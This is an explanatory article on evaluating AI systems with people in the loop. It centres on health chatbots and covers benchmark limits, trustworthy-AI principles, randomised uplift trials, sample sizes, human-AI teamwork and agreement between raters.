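# Human-centred AI evaluation: measuring technical robustness and ethical principles together

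## What is measured, and the parts people play in an evaluation

Human-centred AI evaluation tests an AI system together with the people who use it, judge it or are affected by it. An evaluation is any planned test whose results support a judgement about a system. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, the most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers score without a live user. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat and easy to compare, and they are enough for many purposes, but not for evaluating a chatbot that gives medical advice to the public.

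The models behind such chatbots do very well in examinations. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models on 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing examination. The models scored between 67.5% and 94.7%, and the pass mark for humans is 60%. The best model in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) scored 96.86% on the same questions.

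A health ministry could not decide from these figures whether to offer the chatbot to patients. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of four models on the Spanish examination for specialist training, says bluntly that a headline accuracy figure answers none of the questions a health system would have to ask before doing so. Will a frightened person describe the symptoms well enough for the chatbot to recognise an emergency, and then follow its advice? Does the advice change if the person plays the symptoms down? Is the advice equally good for men and women? Who sees the health data, and who is responsible for a mistake?

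Even the exam score needs scrutiny, because real patients do not come with a list of possible answers. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the four options and asked for free-text answers, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models with special medical training dropped furthest. Some drop is expected, since blind guessing among four options earns 25%. They also checked whether the models had memorised the questions, which are public. Shown only the answer options, the strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four, but accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct. Memorisation therefore seems to be a smaller part of the explanation than the multiple-choice format.

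### Where the subject comes from

People were testing machines and their users together before today's AI. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes the personal-computer boom of the 1980s, when manufacturers still designed mainly for experts. Researchers such as Donald Norman proposed human-centred design as the remedy, and that movement contributed to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. A common method in the field is the usability test, in which a researcher watches someone attempt an ordinary task and records the errors, the time taken and the point at which the person gives up. If half the participants cannot find the print button, the researcher treats this as a fault in the screen's design.

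AI complicates the method. Xu contrasts conventional software, which behaves predictably, with AI systems, whose output is probabilistic and depends on context, and whose behaviour may change as they learn. A usability result for a spreadsheet stays valid until the next version, but one for a chatbot may not, because the chatbot may answer the same patient differently on two evenings.

The ethical side of the subject has a separate origin, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) are the usual reference point. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had appointed, published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, in the group's account, is lawful, ethical and robust, and meets seven requirements:

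- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system;
- technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong;
- privacy and data governance: the operator protects personal data, looks after its quality and controls access to it;
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits and can get an explanation that suits them;
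- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible and involve the people it concerns;
- societal and environmental wellbeing: the system benefits everyone, future generations included, and is environmentally sustainable;
- accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and adequate redress is available.

An ethical principle is a general requirement, such as fairness or privacy, that does not specify how to check whether it is met. Technical robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when inputs, conditions or users change, or when someone attacks it. The expert group listed robustness alongside the other six requirements and tied it to the prevention of harm. The group's definition, which PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety* reproduces, covers changes in the operating environment and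 human or artificial agents that act against the system. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) names the four broader principles behind the list: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

A single test can yield findings about both robustness and fairness. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, published in February 2026, when the consumer chatbot had been on the market for about a month. The evaluation tested triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases, and Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each in 16 variants. The American Academy of Family Physicians' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, reports that the chatbot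 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports a failure of robustness, in that the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when a case played the symptoms down. The researchers also varied the patient's race and gender and found no significant effect, which is evidence about fairness, though a non-significant result does not prove equal treatment.

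Fairness is seldom so easy to test. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 183 publications and concluded that evaluators can use established metrics and test procedures for robustness, while the human-centred requirements also call for judgements about ethics, law and culture. The European Commission's experts turned their seven requirements into a self-assessment checklist, ALTAI, in July 2020, and the EU's later AI Act refers to the guidelines in its preamble. However, a completed checklist mostly records what developers believe about their own system.

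### Four parts people play

People can enter an evaluation of a health chatbot in four capacities, and the resulting numbers describe different things.

A rater reads the outputs and grades them. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, re-ran the 60 triage cases on six other models. They used two language models for most of the grading of free-text answers, then had a physician label a sample of 24 without seeing the models' grades. The physician judged 20 of 23 answers clinically safe. Such ratings describe the text of the answers, and a rater can only guess whether a patient would have understood the advice and acted on it.

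For that, researchers need a user who types in a complaint, reads the reply and decides whether to go to hospital, and they need to measure that decision. Nobody played this part in the ChatGPT Health study. The cases had headings such as "About me", but Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that they also contained exact symptom durations and counts of inhaler uses, and half of them had vital signs and laboratory values. The case writers had already picked out the details that mattered. In randomised trials of medical chatbots with members of the public, users have to do this themselves.

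People also set the standard against which the AI is compared. In the ChatGPT Health study, three physicians independently assigned each case a level of urgency, and the chatbot's answer counted as right when it matched theirs. The choice of people matters. All of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models beat the 60% pass mark, but only two of the six smaller models beat human experts on the same examination. Experts also disagree with each other. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues reviewed 15 contentious answers with their physician, the physician's own judgement of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six. Some of the errors attributed to the model may therefore reflect disagreement between doctors.

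The remaining part is that of the affected person who helps choose the criteria. This may be a patient, a relative, or a nurse whose waiting room fills up because the chatbot sends in people with colds. Herrmann distinguishes people who use AI from people it makes decisions about, and observes that fairness matters especially for people outside the process, who otherwise have only a passive role. No measurement can determine how many needless trips to the emergency department are as bad as one missed emergency, so somebody has to weight the two error rates above, 52% and 65%, before a single overall score makes sense. If the developers do this alone, their preferences shape the score without anyone being told.

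One person may play several of these parts. For example, a patient can try out the chatbot as a user and also sit on the panel that decides how to weigh its mistakes. The description of an evaluation is ambiguous if researchers don't say which part people played. "Doctors evaluated the chatbot" might mean that they graded its answers, used it in their own work or supplied the answer key.

### From an abstract quality to a number

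"Safe triage" is a construct, an abstract quality that a test is supposed to capture but that nobody can observe directly. So testers pick an indicator, an observable quantity that stands in for the construct, such as the share of emergency cases in which the chatbot tells the patient to go to hospital immediately. Most disputes about evaluations are about how well the indicator represents the construct, or how far the result applies beyond the test.

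Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Freyer and colleagues tested it on decision models, which return a choice from a fixed list of options together with probabilities. Each model answered the examination questions three times, and depending on the model, the answer was the same in all three runs for between 92.3% and 100% of questions. For raters, a common statistic is kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

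kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a first study on 17 cases of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had two language models translate free-text answers into the four levels of urgency. The models agreed on 94.7% of answers, with a kappa of 0.921, which implies chance agreement of about a third. A similar pair agreed on only 13 of the 24 answers for the physician's audit, a sample the researchers had deliberately loaded with hard cases. Measured reliability therefore depends on the set of cases. It also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model can give the same wrong answer three times.

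Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. One asthma case from the same study shows how the answer format can affect this. With identical medical content, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got the urgency right in 0 of 25 attempts when it had to reply with a letter from A to D, and in all 25 when it could reply in its own words. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 4 correct attempts to 25, and two Claude models from Anthropic were correct in all 25 in both formats. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, the letter was a poor indicator of the advice a patient would have read.

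Internal validity is how far a study shows that the AI, and nothing else, caused the difference observed. If people with a chatbot choose better care than people without one, the chatbot can be credited only if the two groups were alike to begin with. The same reasoning applies to other supposed causes, including the design of the test. In their first study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that models scored 70.1% on natural, patient-style messages and 63.6% under exam conditions. But the natural version also dropped the background instructions, the requirement to answer with a letter and the ban on clarifying questions. When the team took the original 60 cases and varied the wording and the answer format separately, the advantage reversed. Free-text answers to patient-style messages scored 78.7%, against 81.8% for the original exam-style prompt. Patient-style messages that required a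 letter scored highest, at 84.4%. The second study used different cases from the first and newer versions of some models, so the change of method may not explain the whole reversal, but the new results removed the earlier grounds for crediting natural wording.

External validity is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. The figure of 52% for missed emergencies rests on 64 responses, from four cases in 16 variants each. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran one variant of each case on their six models. They recorded 17% under-triage with the original prompt, all of it on a single asthma case, and 50% when the models answered patient-style messages in free text. In every free-text failure, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the judges had scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many free-text answers also told the patient to check for something and go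 to hospital if it was present, which a test with one message and one reply cannot follow up. These results undermine the use of 52% as a general rate for health chatbots in real conversations. They do not show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies safely, because the team had no access to it and the models they did test also failed on the asthma case.

### What "human-centred" covers

"Human-centred" has no agreed definition. Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2025), in *Understanding Human-Centred AI*, systematically reviewed the literature, partly to clarify the concept. Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues (2023), in *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges*, sought a consensus among 26 experts, who agreed on six demands: AI should serve human wellbeing, be designed responsibly, respect privacy, follow human-centred design principles, have proper governance and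 oversight, and respect people's cognitive capacities. Herrmann sorted 44 aspects from 18 papers into eight groups. One of them, variance, is missing from the EU list. It means offering users several possible outputs to choose from, which Herrmann notes may conflict with safety when safety requires one correct answer.

*What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (Pyae, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to ask practitioners, and proposes 26 attributes of human-centred AI. Pyae extracted 78 attributes from 81 definitions and kept the 15 that appeared in more than half of them. A panel of 15 experts rated the rest and helped select another 11. Then 120 people, many of them software developers, data scientists or project managers, rated the importance of all 26 from 1 to 7, and Pyae divided the attributes into four tiers by average score. "Human values", which covers fairness, transparency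 and privacy, had the highest average (5.91), and "Human emotions" had the lowest (4.82).

The ranking is less certain than the tiers make it appear. The top and bottom attributes are barely more than one point apart, and individual ratings of a typical attribute varied by more than that. "Human control" is in the second tier at 5.38, while "human well-being" is in the third at 5.34. Several entries also overlap, such as "usability" and "user-friendliness", or "human needs" and "user needs", so the survey is better evidence of what practitioners care about than of 26 separate constructs. Technical robustness has no entry of its own. An evaluator who started from this list would test a health chatbot for noticeably different things than one who started from the EU's seven requirements.

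"Stakeholder engagement", the attribute closest to giving affected people a say in the criteria, scored 5.07, which put it in the lowest tier. Pyae acknowledges that the study underrepresented end users and policymakers. A survey of patients might well have produced a higher score.

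## Why a person in the test changes what it measures

A health chatbot's exam score depends on the chatbot, the questions and the marking. When a patient uses the chatbot, the result also depends on the patient. One person mentions chest pain in the first message, and another only when asked. Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities, has a notation for this kind of problem because examiners have long had to compare candidates who had different questions and markers.

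### The parts of a score

The notation comes from generalisability theory, which splits a score into one part for each source of variation. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to tests in which job candidates may use an AI assistant. Their basic equation has terms for the person, the task and the rater. A comparison of several AI systems needs a term for the system as well, and a shortened version then reads:

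score = overall average + system + person + task + rater + (person × system) + error

Every term after the average is a deviation from it, in points. The system term is how far one chatbot lies above or below the others, averaged over all people and tasks. A health ministry would want this figure. The person term covers whatever makes someone do well with any of the chatbots, such as medical knowledge or patience. The task term is the task's difficulty, and the rater term is the rater's strictness, which can drift over time.

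The error term covers everything else, including the AI's own randomness, since each participant sees only one of the possible replies. Peh and colleagues point out that this randomness cannot be separated from other noise using the test scores alone, but testers can estimate it by sending the same input to the system many times. In the shortened equation, the error also includes the interaction between person and task, which is large in educational testing. A candidate's performance on one practical task only weakly predicts their performance on the next, so a dependable score requires many tasks.

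The task term makes scores from separate evaluations hard to compare. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing models tested in very different scenarios makes no sense, and that how similar the scenarios have to be is still an open research question. They want evaluators to publish where their scenarios came from. In their own trial of this, experts from financial services filled in a worksheet on how they use AI, who is affected and what counts as success. The team then used a language model and repeated human review to expand the answers into 107 test scenarios.

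The remaining term, person × system, is how much better or worse a particular person does with a particular system than the separate person and system terms predict. In an invented example, two kinds of patient use two chatbots, and the table gives the percentage who choose the right level of care.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident writers | 80 | 60 |
| Hesitant writers | 50 | 70 |

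With equal numbers of each kind of patient, both chatbots average 65, so the system term is zero for both. Confident writers average 70, so their person term is +5. Adding these terms to the overall average of 65 gives an expected score of 70 for confident writers with chatbot A, but they actually score 80, and the extra 10 points are the interaction. If three-quarters of participants are confident writers, chatbot A scores higher, 72.5 to 62.5, but if three-quarters are hesitant, chatbot B scores higher, 67.5 to 57.5.

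Neither chatbot has changed. Chatbot A's score of 72.5 depends on the people who took part as well as on the chatbot, so a hospital with different patients should expect a different score. If the mix of people is wrong, recruiting more of them in the same proportions makes the result more precise but no more correct. The interaction also connects the technical and ethical findings, because the drop from 80 to 50, which the average of 65 hides, is both a failure of robustness and a problem of fairness for the hesitant writers.

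Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants worked first alone, getting 55.5% right, and then with one of two language models. Without human help, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71% right and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got 39%, so a benchmark would put the models 32 points apart. The difference was much smaller when people used them. GPT-4o raised people's results by an average of 24 points and Llama by 16, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

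Riedl and Weidmann also estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The correlation between them was 0.34 overall and 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone, which made their solo ability easier to measure. People ranked differently with AI than without it, which is an interaction between person and system if "no AI" counts as a system. The evidence that different chatbots suit different people is weaker, since neither model was better than the other at helping users of high or low solo ability. Both models date from 2024, and every question had a fixed set of answers, so the figures may not apply to a worried patient using a current chatbot.

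The form of the exchange also mattered. In these conversations, people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older dataset of 1,621 people working on other tasks, some of whom received one-way advice from an AI and could not reply. On every item the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The "system" in the equation therefore has to include the interface as well as the model.

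A task can also be so easy for the AI that the person hardly matters. Peh and colleagues define a task's AI floor as the success rate of the best effortless strategy, such as pasting in the task and sending back the reply. If people who lack the skill fall back on that strategy, then:

chance of passing = floor + (1 − floor) × chance that the person can do the human part

With a floor of 50%, a task of suitable difficulty gives a third as much information about the person as it would with no floor, so a test needs three times as many such tasks to measure the person equally well. If the floor is near 100%, everyone passes and the score measures the AI. A new model can move the floor, so Peh and colleagues treat changing the model as changing the test.

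### When access to a chatbot is the treatment

A score describes how people did with an AI system. Whether the AI caused the result is a separate matter, and researchers usually approach it through potential outcomes. Each participant has two of these, the result they would get with the AI and the result they would get without it:

effect on one participant = result with AI − result without AI

Nobody can observe the same person's decision both with and without the chatbot, because someone who has already asked it about a rash cannot go back and decide without having asked. A randomised trial instead compares two groups, using chance alone to decide who receives the AI. The groups are therefore alike on average in everything else, and the difference between their average results estimates the AI's average effect. Researchers call the trial an uplift study when it measures how access to AI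 changes people's performance.

The estimate rests on the stable unit treatment value assumption. As *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) explains, this requires that the treatment has no hidden versions and that participants do not interfere with one another. A drug trial can come close to meeting both requirements, because every tablet contains the same dose and one patient's tablet does not affect another patient's blood pressure.

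A chatbot is a less stable treatment than a pill. The provider may update the model halfway through the trial. Even if the model stays fixed, participants write different messages and receive different replies, and some barely use it. If researchers define the treatment as access to one fixed version, then what people type is part of their response, and the trial correctly estimates the effect of access, but not the effect of using the chatbot well. An update during the trial is a worse problem because the average effect then mixes two treatments and describes neither. The 33 recommendations in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore include fixing the model version and logging what participants do. The main analysis should keep participants in their randomly assigned groups, whether or not they used the AI.

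Interference can occur in a school or an office, where someone with access to the AI can pass on a clever prompt or an answer to a colleague without it. It can also occur between strangers if the provider trains the model on conversations during the trial, since one participant's messages may then alter the replies another receives. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that most experiments that web platforms run to compare such models violate the no-interference assumption, even when no network connects the users.

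The control group, which works without the AI under test, raises a related difficulty. Researchers have to decide what its members may use instead and make sure they keep to it. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, a control group with ordinary internet access may encounter AI through search engines, and participants may turn to commercial chatbots after hours. Suppose a chatbot raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it with the same benefit. The control group's average then rises by 5 points, and the trial finds an effect of 15. That figure is meaningful as the benefit of handing out a chatbot that many people already have, but it understates the benefit of the chatbot compared with no AI at all. The practitioners whom Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed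 for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* had met broken assumptions of both kinds.

### How many people a trial needs

Even a trial that meets both assumptions can be too small to be useful. Take one with 110 participants, the median size among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Half get a chatbot and half do not, and roughly 40% of people choose the right level of care. The trial's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. The smallest difference that reaches this power is approximately:

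(z for significance + z for power) × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of people in each group. The z values, from the normal distribution, are 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. The result is 2.80 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 55), or about 26 percentage points. A chatbot that raised the success rate from 40% to 55% would greatly benefit patients, but this trial would miss that improvement more often than not.

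*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. This raises the first z value to 2.81 and the smallest detectable difference to about 34 points.

The number of people needed grows with the square of the precision required. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes nearly 400 people per group at the 5% level and about 650 at the 0.5% level. Testing an interaction takes about four times the sample, according to an estimate in the same guidelines. A researcher would therefore need about 3,000 people, even at the 5% level, to find out whether novices gain 10 points more from a chatbot than experts do.

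Some remedies for broken assumptions also reduce the effective sample size. Assigning whole offices to one condition or the other stops tips from passing between the groups, but colleagues tend to resemble each other, so each additional colleague adds less information than a stranger would. With ten offices of 11 people and a modest correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' results, 110 participants provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The smallest detectable difference rises from 26 points to 37.

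### The most accurate AI and the best team

All this expense would be unnecessary if the AI with the best score on its own always produced the best results with a person. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, show that it need not. In their model, an AI gives a recommendation and states how confident it is. The person either accepts the recommendation at no cost or solves the case personally, at a cost λ in time and effort. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one loses β. If the person solves cases correctly with probability a, accepting is worthwhile when:

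confidence ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

For a person who never makes a mistake (a = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. Below that, the person ignores the AI, so its accuracy on those cases contributes nothing.

In a hypothetical example, two AI systems each handle 100 cases, and each system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. System A is 95% sure on 40 cases and 70% sure on the other 60, so it gets 80 right. System B is 95% sure on 60 cases and 50% sure on the other 40, so it gets 77 right. A person accepts the recommendations made with 95% confidence and solves the remaining cases. With system A, the person accepts 40 recommendations, two of them wrong, and solves 60 cases, for a total value of 66. With system B, the person accepts 60 recommendations, three of them wrong, and solves 40 cases, for a total value of 74. System B's additional mistake loses 2 points, but the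 work saved on 20 cases adds 10.

This argument is logically sound, but the experiments are much less persuasive. Bansal and colleagues trained two types of model on six datasets, four of them real, to maximise the team's expected value instead of accuracy. The expected value rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, but the realised value, based on how the decisions actually turned out, fell in all eight comparisons on real data. For predicting deaths in hospital, the simpler model's expected value rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while its realised value fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but could not remove it. No people took part in the experiments, and the formula that stood in for the person assumed complete trust in the AI's stated confidence, a policy the researchers call dangerous in real settings. The trade-off also depends on the AI having weak spots,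 because a system that was right and confident in 99% of cases would leave the person almost nothing to solve.

In *CentaurBench*, Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested current language models at doing work tasks themselves and at writing advice for a weaker model, which then did the task. The model that did the work best ranked second or lower as an adviser on five of seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did best with no advice. But the worker being advised and the judges were all language models, so the results may not hold for human workers.

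### The dispute over what to test

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want evaluators to make human-AI teams a central focus of testing. Researchers usually regard a problem as solved when an AI working alone beats a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this standard leads developers to build replacements for people and gives them little reason to work on abilities that matter only when an AI works with a person, such as asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty. They would measure the team's results, the effects on the person (learning, mental effort, appropriate trust) and how smoothly the person and the AI work together.

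Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) made a similar case a year earlier in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*. They propose centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI solve a task together. According to the project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, such a test must specify who takes part and with what training, what the interface allows, and how scoring works, including limits on time and computing. Performance Y is then a function f(K, L) of the computing budget K and minutes of human time L. Testers report f(0, L) for the person alone, f(K, 0) for the AI alone and f(K, L) for the two together, and can also calculate how much an additional minute of human time adds to performance.

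This format is useful because it keeps the standalone score as one of three figures. Its weakness is that L counts everyone's minutes the same, whether they come from a nurse or a frightened parent. Averaging therefore hides the person term and the interaction unless testers report results for each group. The lab's own centaur evaluations were still in preparation.

Testing an AI system without users is faster, more precise and easier to repeat. On the 1,273 medical licensing questions mentioned earlier, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, and the test takes only computing time. The difference between two groups of 55 people has a standard error of more than 9 points, and researchers must first get ethical approval and then recruit and instruct the participants. By the time they publish, the provider may have replaced the model. Anyone with the benchmark questions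 and the same model version can run the test again. Researchers can also give two systems identical questions, so differences in difficulty cancel out. If one system does worse, its developers know that users didn't cause the difference.

A standalone test is sometimes the more ethical choice too, because testers should find out that a chatbot recommends lethal doses before patients use it. It also suits AI agents that complete a job with no human help. A team score for such an agent measures an arrangement that nobody uses and that may work less well. Peh and colleagues cite a review of many experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but often worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

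Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this, and propose three tiers:

- standalone benchmarks, as a fast and cheap check of basic capability;
- surrogates for team evaluation, such as simulated users (models that play the part of a human user), for quick work on the design;
- evaluation with real participants, for systems close to deployment or to establish how well teams perform in a new field.

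The tiers are a good answer to the objection about cost and speed. That objection rules out only testing every version of every model with people. A health chatbot would be tested first on the exam, then with simulated patients, and then with members of the public. But the tiers don't settle how to treat a product that is already in use and changes every few weeks. Somebody has to decide which updates are large enough to require a new trial.

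The other replies on cost are weaker. Kulveit and colleagues cite LMArena, a leaderboard based on public votes, as a precedent for crowdsourcing, but those votes record which answer people prefer, not what they achieved with it. The paper also mentions firms that recruit patients for clinical trials, which shows that researchers can outsource recruitment but not that doing so is cheap. Kulveit and colleagues concede that current simulated users probably underrepresent human biases, fatigue, emotions and diversity, and would not use them to replace real participants.

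The best reply to the concern about repeatability is experimental design. If every participant works both with and without the AI, differences between people largely cancel out. Where a person's two results correlate at 0.5, the trial that needed nearly 800 people to detect a 10-point difference needs about 190. People may learn or tire between the two rounds, so researchers have to vary the order and use different tasks. This design resolves the concern, provided that someone pays for an adequate sample. Another suggestion is to make use of human variability by testing how well an AI adapts to different users. That is a different and perhaps worthwhile test, but it doesn't resolve the concern because its results would be just as noisy.

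Kulveit and colleagues use self-driving cars as their example of systems that work alone. They agree that these systems need thorough standalone tests, but add that other drivers share the road, operators monitor the fleet and a human driver may have to take over. This is a convincing reason to include the operators and the car's own driver in the test, since a standalone test would miss their part in the outcome. It is less convincing for everyone else on the road. Pedestrians, for example, are affected by the car but aren't part of any team, so a test of teamwork would not protect them.

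The paper also relies on evidence too weak to support its claims. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues' work as an empirical study showing that greater accuracy can reduce a team's performance because people struggle to predict complex models. But that work had no human participants, and the effect arose from which cases the AI was confident about. Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument, that different benchmarks would lead to AI that complements workers, is plausible but untested. The case for team evaluation doesn't depend on that argument, because a ministry that wants to know how patients will fare with a chatbot needs patients in the test.

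Kulveit and colleagues suggest using real problems from open-source software projects for a first team benchmark. Developers would work alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI that works separately and hands over its results. In a fourth condition, the AI would work alone. Testers would record how many problems were solved, whether developers were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and how well developers did without help before and after. If each developer attempted one problem and success rates were near 40%, detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between any two of the three conditions with people would take more than 1,100 developers. Giving each developer several problems would reduce that number, by an amount that depends on how much developers differ from one another.

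## Studies that use people as raters

Rating studies are much cheaper than trials because raters judge answers without having to act on them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers on eight criteria, producing 8,640 ratings. A trial with only three participants would be too small to be useful. But the results of a rating study depend heavily on how researchers word the question, whom they ask and how they combine the ratings.

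### Three ways to ask

A rubric is a list of criteria against which raters check an answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, has 48,562 criteria written by physicians. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), each criterion carries positive or negative points, so an answer might gain points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and lose some for naming a wrong dose. Other benchmarks give no partial credit. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, which gives AI agents 100 tasks in electronic health records and counts a task as done only if the agent passes every checkpoint. If each task had seven checkpoints and failures were independent, an agent that passed 90% of checkpoints would complete only 48% of tasks.

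Van der Maden and Zhu (2024), in *Blind Spot in Human-centered AI Evaluation*, want rubric criteria to come from users, because a rubric doesn't measure what its writers left out. For example, users would keep diaries of their experiences with a system and then sort them into criteria at a workshop. This is a position paper, and it doesn't test whether such rubrics work better.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Raters don't have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means, but the comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good. If both answers tell a heart-attack patient to lie down and wait, the rater can still pick one.

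In harm labelling, raters judge whether an answer is acceptable at all. For DICES-990, a dataset that *SimBench* (2025) describes, 173 raters in the United States and India read conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether its last reply was unsafe for any reason. The question is deliberately broad, so two raters can both say "yes" for unrelated reasons.

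### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters label 100 answers, and each flags 20 as harmful.

| | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flags | 10 | 10 |
| Rater 1 passes | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 answers, which sounds good. But if both had flagged 20 answers at random, they would have agreed on about 68, with 4 flagged by both and 64 passed by both. Cohen's kappa, the statistic introduced earlier, corrects for this:

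kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If each rater had flagged 50 answers and they had agreed on 40 of those flags, raw agreement would again be 80%, but kappa would be 0.6. Similar raw agreement can also come with different kappas in real data. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), raters judged the relevance of search results for engineering documents. One pair agreed on 72.8% of items and another on 77.2%, yet kappa was 0.36 for both. A third pair agreed on 76.7% of items, and its kappa was 0.51.

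Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement coefficient, handles any number of raters and can treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, and gives 0.71 for the table above, where kappa gives 0.375. A claim of "high agreement" is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers name the coefficient.

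Physicians grading health chatbots agree only moderately. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two graders, who marked criteria as met 77% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.37, almost the same as in the invented example. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, kappa between two physicians was 0.51. Their overall scores for the same case differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is a perfect score. That is larger than the gap between many models on a leaderboard.

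In HealthBench, consistent differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% combines real differences between answers with disagreement about particular cases. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Benchmark writers could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by supplying more complete cases, though missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation.

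### Mistakes and differences in values

Better cases and more training can reduce disagreement that comes from raters' mistakes, but not disagreement that comes from wanting different things from a chatbot. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had a detailed rubric and practised using it in a 90-minute session. Even so, their agreement (ICC) was between 0.09 and 0.30 on every criterion, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. They disagreed more about answers to suicidal users than about answers to people with attention disorders.

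The clearest case is the boundaries criterion, which measures how well an answer conveys the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a score of 2 out of 5. Of the 170 answers a colleague scored 4, this psychiatrist scored 163 a 2, a pattern too regular to come from careless mistakes. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a good score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both views are defensible, but averaging the two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

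The study is less conclusive about the other criteria. It had only three raters, and reliability is also low when the answers differ little in quality. The paper is inconsistent about whether a high score on the two harm criteria means more harm or less, so it is difficult to say who was strict overall. A rubric that specified whether the reminder was required could also have made the psychiatrists' scores on boundaries agree, but whoever wrote it would then have decided the question of values for them.

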